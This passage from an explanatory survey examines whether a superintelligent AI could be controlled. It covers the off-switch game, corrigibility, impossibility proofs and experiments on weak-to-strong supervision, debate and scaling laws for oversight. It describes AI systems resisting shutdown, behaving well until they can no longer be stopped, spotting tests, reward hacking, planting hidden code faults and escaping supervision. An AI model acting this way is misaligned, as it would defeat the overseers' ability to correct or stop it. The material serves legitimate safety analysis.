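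The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome. No agent of this kind could do better than to have it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to predict little about machines in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't get close to absolute power and seeking it is dangerous. The argument would predict much more about a machine with a good chance of gaining that much power. Greater ability would therefore give a machine more reason to resist control, as well as a better chance of succeeding.

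Tarsney doesn't claim that real machines will have anything like random goals. One agent can also have power without reducing another's. He describes friends ordering a pizza who would each accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### The off-switch game

A machine might resist people even if its only goal were to help them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off has a value of 0.

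For example, suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that an action is worth +10 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits, a person who never makes mistakes will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

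Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is worth 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 9 − 11*e*. Acting at once is better if *e* is above 2/11, or about 18%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect supervisor | Error rate above which acting is better |
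|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

The robot therefore defers less as it grows more confident and its supervisor becomes less reliable, and both are likely as machines surpass people. A robot that is 99.9% confident should ignore a supervisor who is wrong once in 400 decisions. That is the right choice if its confidence is justified, but a robot that is confidently wrong also has very little reason to wait, even though people most need to stop it then.

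Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by letting a perfectly rational person decide whether it should act, and does better if it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. They then model people who make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which is more realistic than assuming a fixed error rate. Their example of an unreliable supervisor is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

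Designers could make a robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who can send the robot a message and finds that the person has no incentive to lie. This removes dishonesty as a source of error, but an honest supervisor can still misjudge a plan too complicated to follow.

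The original game also covers only one decision, and the robot can learn what the person wants only by waiting for the person to decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide what to do. A robot with a goal other than helping the person would have even less reason to wait, because it would learn nothing from the person's decision about how to achieve that goal.

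### Machines that accept correction

A corrigible system lets people correct it, change it or switch it off. In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to give a machine this quality without changing how it otherwise behaves. The obvious method is to reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses a button, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose the machine expects a reward of 7 for carrying on with its task. A reward of 5 for shutting down gives it a reason to stop people from pressing the button, while a reward of 9 gives it a reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by misbehaving.

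Soares and colleagues looked for a way to make a machine value being shut down exactly as much as continuing to run, however much it expected to gain by continuing. An indifferent machine would have no reason to disable its shutdown button, but it would also have no reason to repair the button if it broke or to build one into its successor. Even a slight advantage in bypassing the button could lead the machine to do so.

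A machine could also always obey a shutdown button but still influence the person who decides whether to press it. A rule against influencing people would be too broad, since it would also forbid honest warnings. The designers would have to define the difference between informing someone and manipulating them, which people often disagree about.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training machines to have no preference about how long they run. Such a machine would still prefer doing a task well to doing it badly in the same amount of time, but would not give up anything to delay its shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), he and his colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid, where pressing a button gave them more time. The agents received less reward if they kept choosing the same run length, and they learned to vary it while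 still collecting coins efficiently. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour in a very simple setting, though these agents had little ability to resist control.

### Whether training can give a machine the right goals

Even if designers knew exactly what goal they wanted, they would still have to get it into the machine. MIRI argues that current methods can't do this reliably. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than writing the goals in directly, and many different goals could produce the same outputs.

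MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for how many descendants they left. People ended up wanting other things, such as sweet and fatty food, that used to go along with having descendants. Once technology made junk food possible, the same tastes began to harm them. MIRI expects training to give machines similar substitutes for the intended goal, and pursuing these would no longer achieve that goal when the machine became more capable or its circumstances changed.

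This has happened on a small scale. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place with plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head, which blocked its view of the plants.

More training would correct these mistakes, but MIRI doubts that it would work on a superintelligence. A machine that had the wrong goal and understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped, so its good behaviour would be no evidence of good goals. MIRI compares training to teaching a tiger not to eat its trainer, because the tiger learns to avoid the whip but doesn't come to care whether the trainer lives.

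Critics can reply that a trained system need not pursue a single goal at all costs. MIRI's argument is most worrying if the system is a coherent maximiser, meaning that all its choices serve one fixed scale of value. Some researchers expect training to produce such systems, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and training would weed out such agents. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument. If training instead produces a mixture of aims and habits, as people seem to have, then stopping when asked could be one of them. Developers can reward machines for accepting correction from people, whereas evolution never rewarded people for accepting correction from evolution.

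Thorstad adds that language models understand what people mean much better than the simple agents in these examples did. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because the aim was to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad argues that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to mistake collecting keys for the point of the game. He also argues that no known case of a misdirected goal comes close to what a catastrophe would require.

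The cancer test is weak evidence about what a machine would do. MIRI points out that a system can give the right answers in an ethics test without having human values, and the test gave GPT-4o no incentive to answer differently. However, training can build on a machine's understanding of human values, whereas evolution had no such understanding to build on. It remains uncertain whether a machine would be motivated to act on that understanding, and agents have since exceeded their instructions in real incidents, which a later section examines.

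MIRI also expects commercial pressure to make machines more single-minded. Long projects run into unexpected problems, so a machine that can finish them must persist and find ways around those problems. MIRI considers this practically the same as pursuing a goal. It cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned further ahead than earlier models and was also more tenacious.

A machine could persist at a task without resisting the people who set it. A good building contractor works around late deliveries and bad weather for months, yet stops when the client cancels the job. Developers could train machines to behave the same way by rewarding them both for working around obstacles and for stopping when told to. We don't know whether a machine trained this way would still stop once it could safely ignore the instruction. Developers can test this by staging a fake opportunity to disobey, but a more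 capable machine is more likely to recognise the test.

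## Whether control can be proved possible or impossible

Some researchers have tried to prove, before anyone builds a superintelligence, whether it could be controlled. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, complains that people work on the control problem without first showing that it can be solved, which is the normal first step in computer science. He found no proof that control is possible and no rigorous proof by earlier writers that it is impossible. The lack of a proof for one conclusion is not evidence for the other.

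### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. A program that counts to ten halts, while one that counts upward with no stopping point doesn't. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is false.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt.

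1. Suppose somebody has written Tester, which always answers this question correctly.
2. Use it to write a second program, Contrary, which reads the code of any program and asks Tester whether that program halts when given its own code as input. If Tester answers yes, Contrary runs forever. If Tester answers no, Contrary stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own code. If Tester predicts that it will halt, it runs forever, and if Tester predicts that it will run forever, it halts.
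4. Tester is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this result to safety. They grant an exact definition of harm, then ask for a program that can determine whether running any given program on any given input will harm people.

1. Take any program T and any input. Write a wrapper that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
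2. T can't hurt anyone while it is isolated, so the wrapper is harmful only if T halts.
3. A perfect test for harm, applied to the wrapper, would therefore reveal whether T halts.
4. This works for every T and every input, so the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

To extend the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it in every case.

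The proof is valid, but it has little to do with superintelligence. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that its core goes back to Henry Gordon Rice. He showed in 1953 that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no test can tell for every program whether it behaves that way. For example, no test can tell for every program whether it will ever print the word "hello". Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and that no phone has yet started a nuclear war.

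### Approving only what a checker can verify

Turing's proof rules out a test that is right about every program, but not a checker that can answer "can't tell" and approves only the programs it can verify. Linux, for example, lets users run small programs inside the core of the operating system, but its checker rejects any program it can't show will finish. This means it also rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then have to simplify.

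CSER similarly argues that engineers could in principle design the machine itself not to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this and answered that formal verification works only for restricted kinds of program, such as train scheduling, and that a machine restricted in this way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. That is a serious practical objection, but it concerns how useful a verifiable machine would be, which the halting problem doesn't settle.

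They illustrate the difficulty with the "busy beaver" problem, which asks for the largest number of symbols that one of Turing's simple machines, of a given size, can write and still eventually halt. No general method can answer this for every size. When they wrote, the answer was unknown even for machines with five internal states, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of them. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the answer is 4,098. So people can solve particular cases without a general method, but the effort rises steeply with size, and any superintelligence would be vastly larger than a five-state machine.

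The proof also depends on what the machine can do and how long it can run. If the machine has no harmful action available, the wrapper can't do any harm. If the machine always stops after a fixed number of steps, a tester can in principle run T for that many steps to see whether it halts in time. The practical problem is then predicting how the machine's actions would affect the outside world, which is hard for reasons unrelated to Turing's proof.

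Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks could have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Alfonseca went further when he told the journalist Pearson (2016) that it would not be feasible to make sure a superintelligence never causes harm. His theorem supports this claim if "make sure" means being certain about every possible program, but it has no bearing on whether people could be confident about one carefully designed machine.

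### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described another limit in 1956. His law of requisite variety applies to regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep a result steady despite disturbances. Roughly, a regulator needs as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different treatment.

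Suppose a heater must keep a room at 20°C when the temperature outside may be 0, 5, 10 or 15°C. Four settings, which add 20, 15, 10 or 5 degrees, are enough. The table shows what happens if the heater has only two settings.

| Outside | Room with 20 degrees added | Room with 10 degrees added |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 20°C | 10°C |
| 5°C | 25°C | 15°C |
| 10°C | 30°C | 20°C |
| 15°C | 35°C | 25°C |

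The heater can reach 20°C on only two of the four kinds of day. In general, if the same response to different disturbances always gives different results, a regulator with *R* responses to *D* disturbances can't get fewer than *D*/*R* different results. Here that is 4/2 = 2, so at best the room is sometimes at 20°C and sometimes at 25°C.

The law's condition about different results limits what it proves about controlling a more capable machine. People sometimes cite the law as proof that nobody could control one, because the machine could do far more things than its supervisors could respond to. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, a person can choose among only about a thousand responses each second. But cutting a computer's power has the same effect whatever the computer was calculating, so one response can deal with millions of disturbances. Likewise, a machine without an internet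 connection can't send any of the billions of messages it might compose. The law is more worrying when a machine has so many ways to affect the world that no single response stops them all, or when people depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes requisite variety one of four conditions for control. The others are the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough agreement between the goals of the system's parts. To have requisite variety, a regulator needs enough strength and reach as well as enough available responses. It also has to react in time, since the right response may achieve nothing if a supervisor gives it an hour late.

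Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, which shifts attention from the machine to what people want. By this definition, a country could keep control of its food supply without controlling every AI system involved in it, or lose control because of a system far less capable than a superintelligence. They treat control as a matter of degree, so their use of Ashby's law helps to find weak points in an arrangement but doesn't prove that controlling a superior machine is impossible.

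### Aguirre's three arguments

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre gives three reasons to think that a superintelligence could not meet his five requirements for meaningful control. The first is that control puts people in conflict with something faster and better at strategy, and he expects them to lose no matter what constraints they impose at the start.

This assumes that the machine opposes its supervisors and has enough freedom to act on its opposition. It also gives too little weight to the starting position. The best chess program, left with only its king, will lose to any competent player who still has a queen. A machine with very few permissions might be in an equally weak position. Unlike a chess program, however, a machine that talks to people might persuade them to give it more permissions.

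Aguirre's argument about speed applies even if the machine is perfectly aligned. If it thinks 50 times faster than its supervisors, a review that takes them a day lasts 50 days for the machine. The machine gets ahead of them only if it is allowed to keep working during the review. Its operators could make it wait, but a machine that did an hour's worth of thinking in 72 seconds and then waited an hour for approval would be idle 98% of the time.

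People could avoid most of that delay by reviewing fewer decisions and relying on the operating boundaries and automatic checks that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests. This helps more with speed than with understanding, because somebody still has to judge whether the boundaries are right.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) explains why extra layers of review may help less than they seem to. Rost considers a superintelligence with limited authority to govern, and argues that safeguards that are normally independent begin to fail together because they all depend on people understanding what the machine is doing. For example, three reviewers who each miss one dangerous plan in ten will all miss the same plan only one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but may still do so one time in ten if the plans they miss are too complicated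 for any person to follow. Rost thinks better institutions could limit such a machine's scope and make the arrangement more resilient, but could not make the machine's reasons intelligible to the people it governs.

Aguirre's remaining argument is that competition and the savings from delegation push companies to weaken controls, and that some systems may spread beyond anyone's reach. This is a strong reason to expect poor control in practice, but different laws or incentives could change these conditions. Aguirre allows that people might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence by using formally verified systems and expanding their abilities gradually and with extreme care, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His conclusion therefore applies to the way companies build AI now rather than to every possible machine.

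### Software without errors

Yampolskiy argues for a stronger conclusion, that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, but he focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments uses a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might stop in the middle of the motorway, or pull over where it is safe. It might infer that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to the next rest area. A more independent car wouldn't wait for an order, and might take the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. As the car gets better at serving the passenger's interests, the passenger makes fewer decisions. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both safety and control, because people who keep control may give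 harmful orders. But people can use any powerful tool to do harm. The argument shows that control doesn't guarantee safety, not that control is impossible.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy makes his best-known argument by asking how likely people are to create "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and keep it that way for a century or more. He compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine.

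The length of time matters. If the chance of disaster is 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 37%, compared with 99% if the yearly chance is 0.01%. But even an unlimited period doesn't make disaster certain if the risk falls fast enough. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all future years would be about 2%. Yampolskiy could reply that the risk will rise, because the machines will keep getting more capable and changing their own code, and a proof about the old code may not cover the new code.

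The argument also treats any bug as fatal. Large programs nearly always contain bugs, but most bugs do little damage because they affect something unimportant or another part of the system catches them. Disaster requires an error that gets past every safeguard and that people can't undo. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to compare Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures appearing along the way.

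Yampolskiy also quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who is not optimistic about control. Yudkowsky argues that calling safe AI impossible in theory is a claim about every possible design, so one working example would refute it.

### Proofs about particular machines

Engineers have proved that some useful software is correct. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked properly.

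In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that AI systems write such proofs themselves. As with Lean, people would only have to trust the small program that checks the proofs, not the AI. AI systems have since written many proofs that Lean accepts, so writing them may no longer be the main obstacle.

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The scheme needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the AI's outputs meet the specification in any world that fits the model. For example, a verifier might prove that a program for operating a dam never lets the water rise above a certain level, provided that rainfall stays below a stated maximum. If the model leaves out landslides, a landslide could still make the dam overflow even though the proof is valid.

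The scheme should work best for software, chips and machinery with well-understood parts. Nobody knows how to write an accurate model of a whole society, or a specification of "no harm to people" that a verifier could use. The formal version might also differ from what people meant, as Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes proof. And a proof about one company's machine doesn't stop another company from building a machine without one.

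### Machines that answer but do not act

The argument that a machine would resist shutdown depends on the machine pursuing a goal over a long period. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the evidence and give each a probability. Another would answer questions by weighing what the different theories predict.

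Such a system could also serve as a safety check on a more active AI agent. Before the agent took an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple rule would block it if the chance was too high. The threshold would have to depend on how many actions the agent took. If the agent took a million actions a day and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a rule that allowed that level of risk would let through about 100 harmful actions daily.

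This design avoids much of the problem of motives, but people could easily turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and having a program carry out the answers. Predictions can also change what they predict, as when a forecast of a bank failure causes a run on the bank. If the Scientist AI were used to guard against a separate AI agent, it would have to foresee harm at least as well as that agent could cause it, so it might need to be superhuman too.

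Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a broader class of "Tool AI". He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that developers could build very useful machines without combining all three. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman in its one domain but lacks generality. He also considers superintelligence uncontrollable, but his pessimism is about this combination, not every machine that surpasses people.

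Tool AI faces the same commercial objection as Drexler's separate services, which is that customers often want one system to do the whole job. Aguirre therefore wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and to hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. He considers the caps enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips. But the caps would have to last, and more efficient software would let developers do more under the same cap each year.

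### Limits on permissions and knowledge

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a very intelligent machine still can't do much without knowledge and permission to act. He scores a machine's intelligence (*I*), its relevant knowledge (*K*) and its control (*C*, the actions it can actually take) from 0 to 1, and writes its competence as

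*I* × *K* × *C* + *K* × *C* + *C*

If knowledge and control are both 0.1, raising intelligence from 0.1 to 1 increases competence only from 0.111 to 0.12. Raising control to 1 instead, with intelligence left at 0.1, increases competence to 1.11. But Luuk chose the formula to express his view of how intelligence, knowledge and control are related, so the calculation illustrates his argument but isn't evidence for it.

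He also simulated agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. He defined an agent's intelligence as the probability β that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, with a probability *r* of finding a useful one. Its chance of success on each try is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first progresses about 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the first agent's advantage approaches but never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9/0.1).

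Slow tests mattered more than intelligence in some of the simulations. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a physical experiment rather than a digital one, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4. Requiring authorisation for some steps also reduced the advantage of intelligence, cutting the stronger agent's lead over the weaker one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in the digital setting.

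The ceiling on the advantage follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. In his model, agents can choose well among their hypotheses, but greater intelligence doesn't let them design a quicker test or run a thousand tests at once. A real superintelligence might do both. The results about delay are more convincing, because a compulsory wait slows any machine that can't avoid it. But this assumes that the machine's permissions hold, and it might use its intelligence to gain more. Luuk doesn't dispute that an intelligent system with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure. He also concedes that his limits are weaker in purely digital fields, where tests are fast, so he recommends designs in which important actions must pass through a physical step.

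Limits on knowledge are harder to apply to a general system, because models trained on public text already contain much useful knowledge. Withholding information works better for things the machine has never seen, such as passwords or unpublished research, but it becomes a bigger drawback if people want the machine's help with those things.

### Guaranteed control and acceptable risk

The impossibility arguments are strongest against a guarantee that covers every machine, in all circumstances, forever. People don't demand such a guarantee of other dangerous technology. Aviation regulators, for example, require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be extremely improbable, which they take to mean no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can meet this standard without proving that a crash is impossible.

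An air crash kills hundreds of people at most, whereas a superintelligence might kill everyone. Yampolskiy writes that where existential risks are concerned "there is no such thing as partial safety". The stakes justify a much stricter standard, but a 0.01% risk of extinction is still far better than a 10% risk, even if people would be right to refuse both. Somebody would have to decide what risk is acceptable, over what period and in return for what benefits, because this can't be proved mathematically.

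It is also hard to show that a machine meets a strict standard. Testers need about 30,000 uses without a failure to establish by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. To establish with the same confidence that an aircraft fails less than once in a billion flight hours, a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years without a failure. Aircraft engineers rely instead on backup systems and on a detailed understanding of how each part fails. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, and even 30,000 successful trials would prove little about a machine that could tell when people were testing it.

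## Experiments on supervising a more capable system

If nobody can prove that a superintelligence is safe, people will have to judge it by its work, some of which may be too difficult for them to evaluate. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods that help a weaker supervisor judge or train a stronger system. Researchers test these methods on stand-ins for a superintelligence, such as a large AI model supervised by a smaller one, or an AI that has read a text its human judge has not seen.

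### Training a strong model with a weak one

Developers train chatbots partly by asking people to rate answers and then rewarding the model for the kind of answers people prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people can't. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman machine.

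1. They trained the small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the large model, the "student", on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the highest score it could reach (the ceiling).

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had closed:

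Performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has gained 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the result is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would also score 60, and the result would be 0.

A student can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from its original training on text, so the supervisor's labels only have to show it what the task is. Similarly, a poor speller who underlines misspelled words can show a good speller what to look for, even with a few mistakes.

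Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
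| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings |

The confidence reward encourages the student to keep its own answer when the label differs. For the widest gap between models, it raised the typical result on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. The reward helps when the student is right, but it could also strengthen a mistaken belief or an unwanted aim.

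The poor result on predicting people's preferences is the most worrying, because developers use this kind of prediction to train chatbots. On chess, the share recovered also fell as the student grew, which is a bad sign for supervising much larger models.

When the gap between the models was large, the student often became more accurate during training and then less accurate as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tests, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points. But Burns and colleagues could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which the supervisors of a superhuman machine would not have.

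Later work supports this view. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's errors and finds that these errors depend mainly on the quality of the supervisor and on what the training rewards. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer. The classifier learned from one science test and worked to some degree on other subjects and harder questions, so it might help developers decide when to ignore a weak supervisor.

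Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, their large models had no practice at imitating small ones, whereas a superhuman model trained on human writing would be very good at predicting what people would say. It might learn to give the answers its supervisors expect, including wrong ones. Second, the large models had probably seen human answers to similar questions in their original training, but no text contains superhuman answers for a future model to learn from.

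### Debate

A weaker judge may do better if somebody points out the flaws in an answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a tool marked any quotation that appeared in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

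| Judge | Accuracy without help | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

There were two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. This is encouraging because AI systems can already out-persuade expert humans, and each persuader in a debate at least has an opponent.

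However, the only thing the judges lacked was access to the story, which they could have understood. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may be better at reasoning as well as better informed. They also point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct.

Debate has helped less when the judge can see all the evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges programming problems and visual logic puzzles, along with a stronger model's solutions. Another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with each solution. In three of five pairs of models, the judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when only the solution's author argued for it. The score combines how well judges identify correct and incorrect solutions. Most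 of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further argument added almost nothing.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked the solution directly much less often when it had a critic's opinion to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that debate needs both a critic that knows more than the judge and a judge that can check what the critic says. A superhuman critic would probably know more than a human judge, but the judge might struggle to check its claims.

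Results with people have also been less impressive outside Khan and colleagues' reading test. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online, asked them about unfamiliar science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

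That is a real improvement, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing, because each of the five conditions had only about 100 people. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. The results may differ from those of Khan and colleagues partly because that team trained its judges and kept the better ones, whereas each participant here saw only one debate or adviser.

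In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The study also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers about twice as often as wrong ones. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. So a company that wants to add judges should probably use different models rather than more copies of the same one.

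Evidence that truth has a natural advantage is also mixed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems arguing for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people were unsure of the answer. False claims did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. These conversations had no opposing debater, so the results show why a judge needs one but don't show that debate fails.

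Developers can also use debate to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and the first replies before an AI judge decides. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Carro and colleagues describe the study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. They also cite a separate experiment in which debaters trained on mathematics learned to exploit the judge, even though the judge's accuracy improved.

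### How supervision changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly supervision gets harder as the supervised system becomes more capable. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model with a 400-point lead over another should win about 10 votes in 11.

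The models then played four games, each as the supervisor and as the system trying to defeat supervision. Engels and colleagues gave every model a separate rating in each role. If the supervisor's rating is *G* and the system's is *H*, the supervisor's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

They fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability and used the lines to estimate how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points above its supervisor in general ability.

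| Game | The supervisor's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so debate's advantage over the rest is smaller than it looks. The other figures are too low to justify relying on such supervision alone.

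Whether general ability helped the supervisor or the supervised system more depended on the task. In Debate and Wargames, supervisors performed better as their general ability increased, while the systems they supervised hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, the systems gained more than the supervisors, because stronger models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, though they were no better at hiding it. Developers might therefore keep more control by choosing tasks in which ability helps the supervisor most.

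The success rates in the table already assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the original supervisor, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating, both as a supervisor and as the system being supervised.

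| Number of steps | Success if equally able players have equal chances | Success if the game gives the supervisor a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Smaller steps make each check easier but add more chances to fail. In this example, they help only when the task already favours the supervisor, and even then two steps are better than four.

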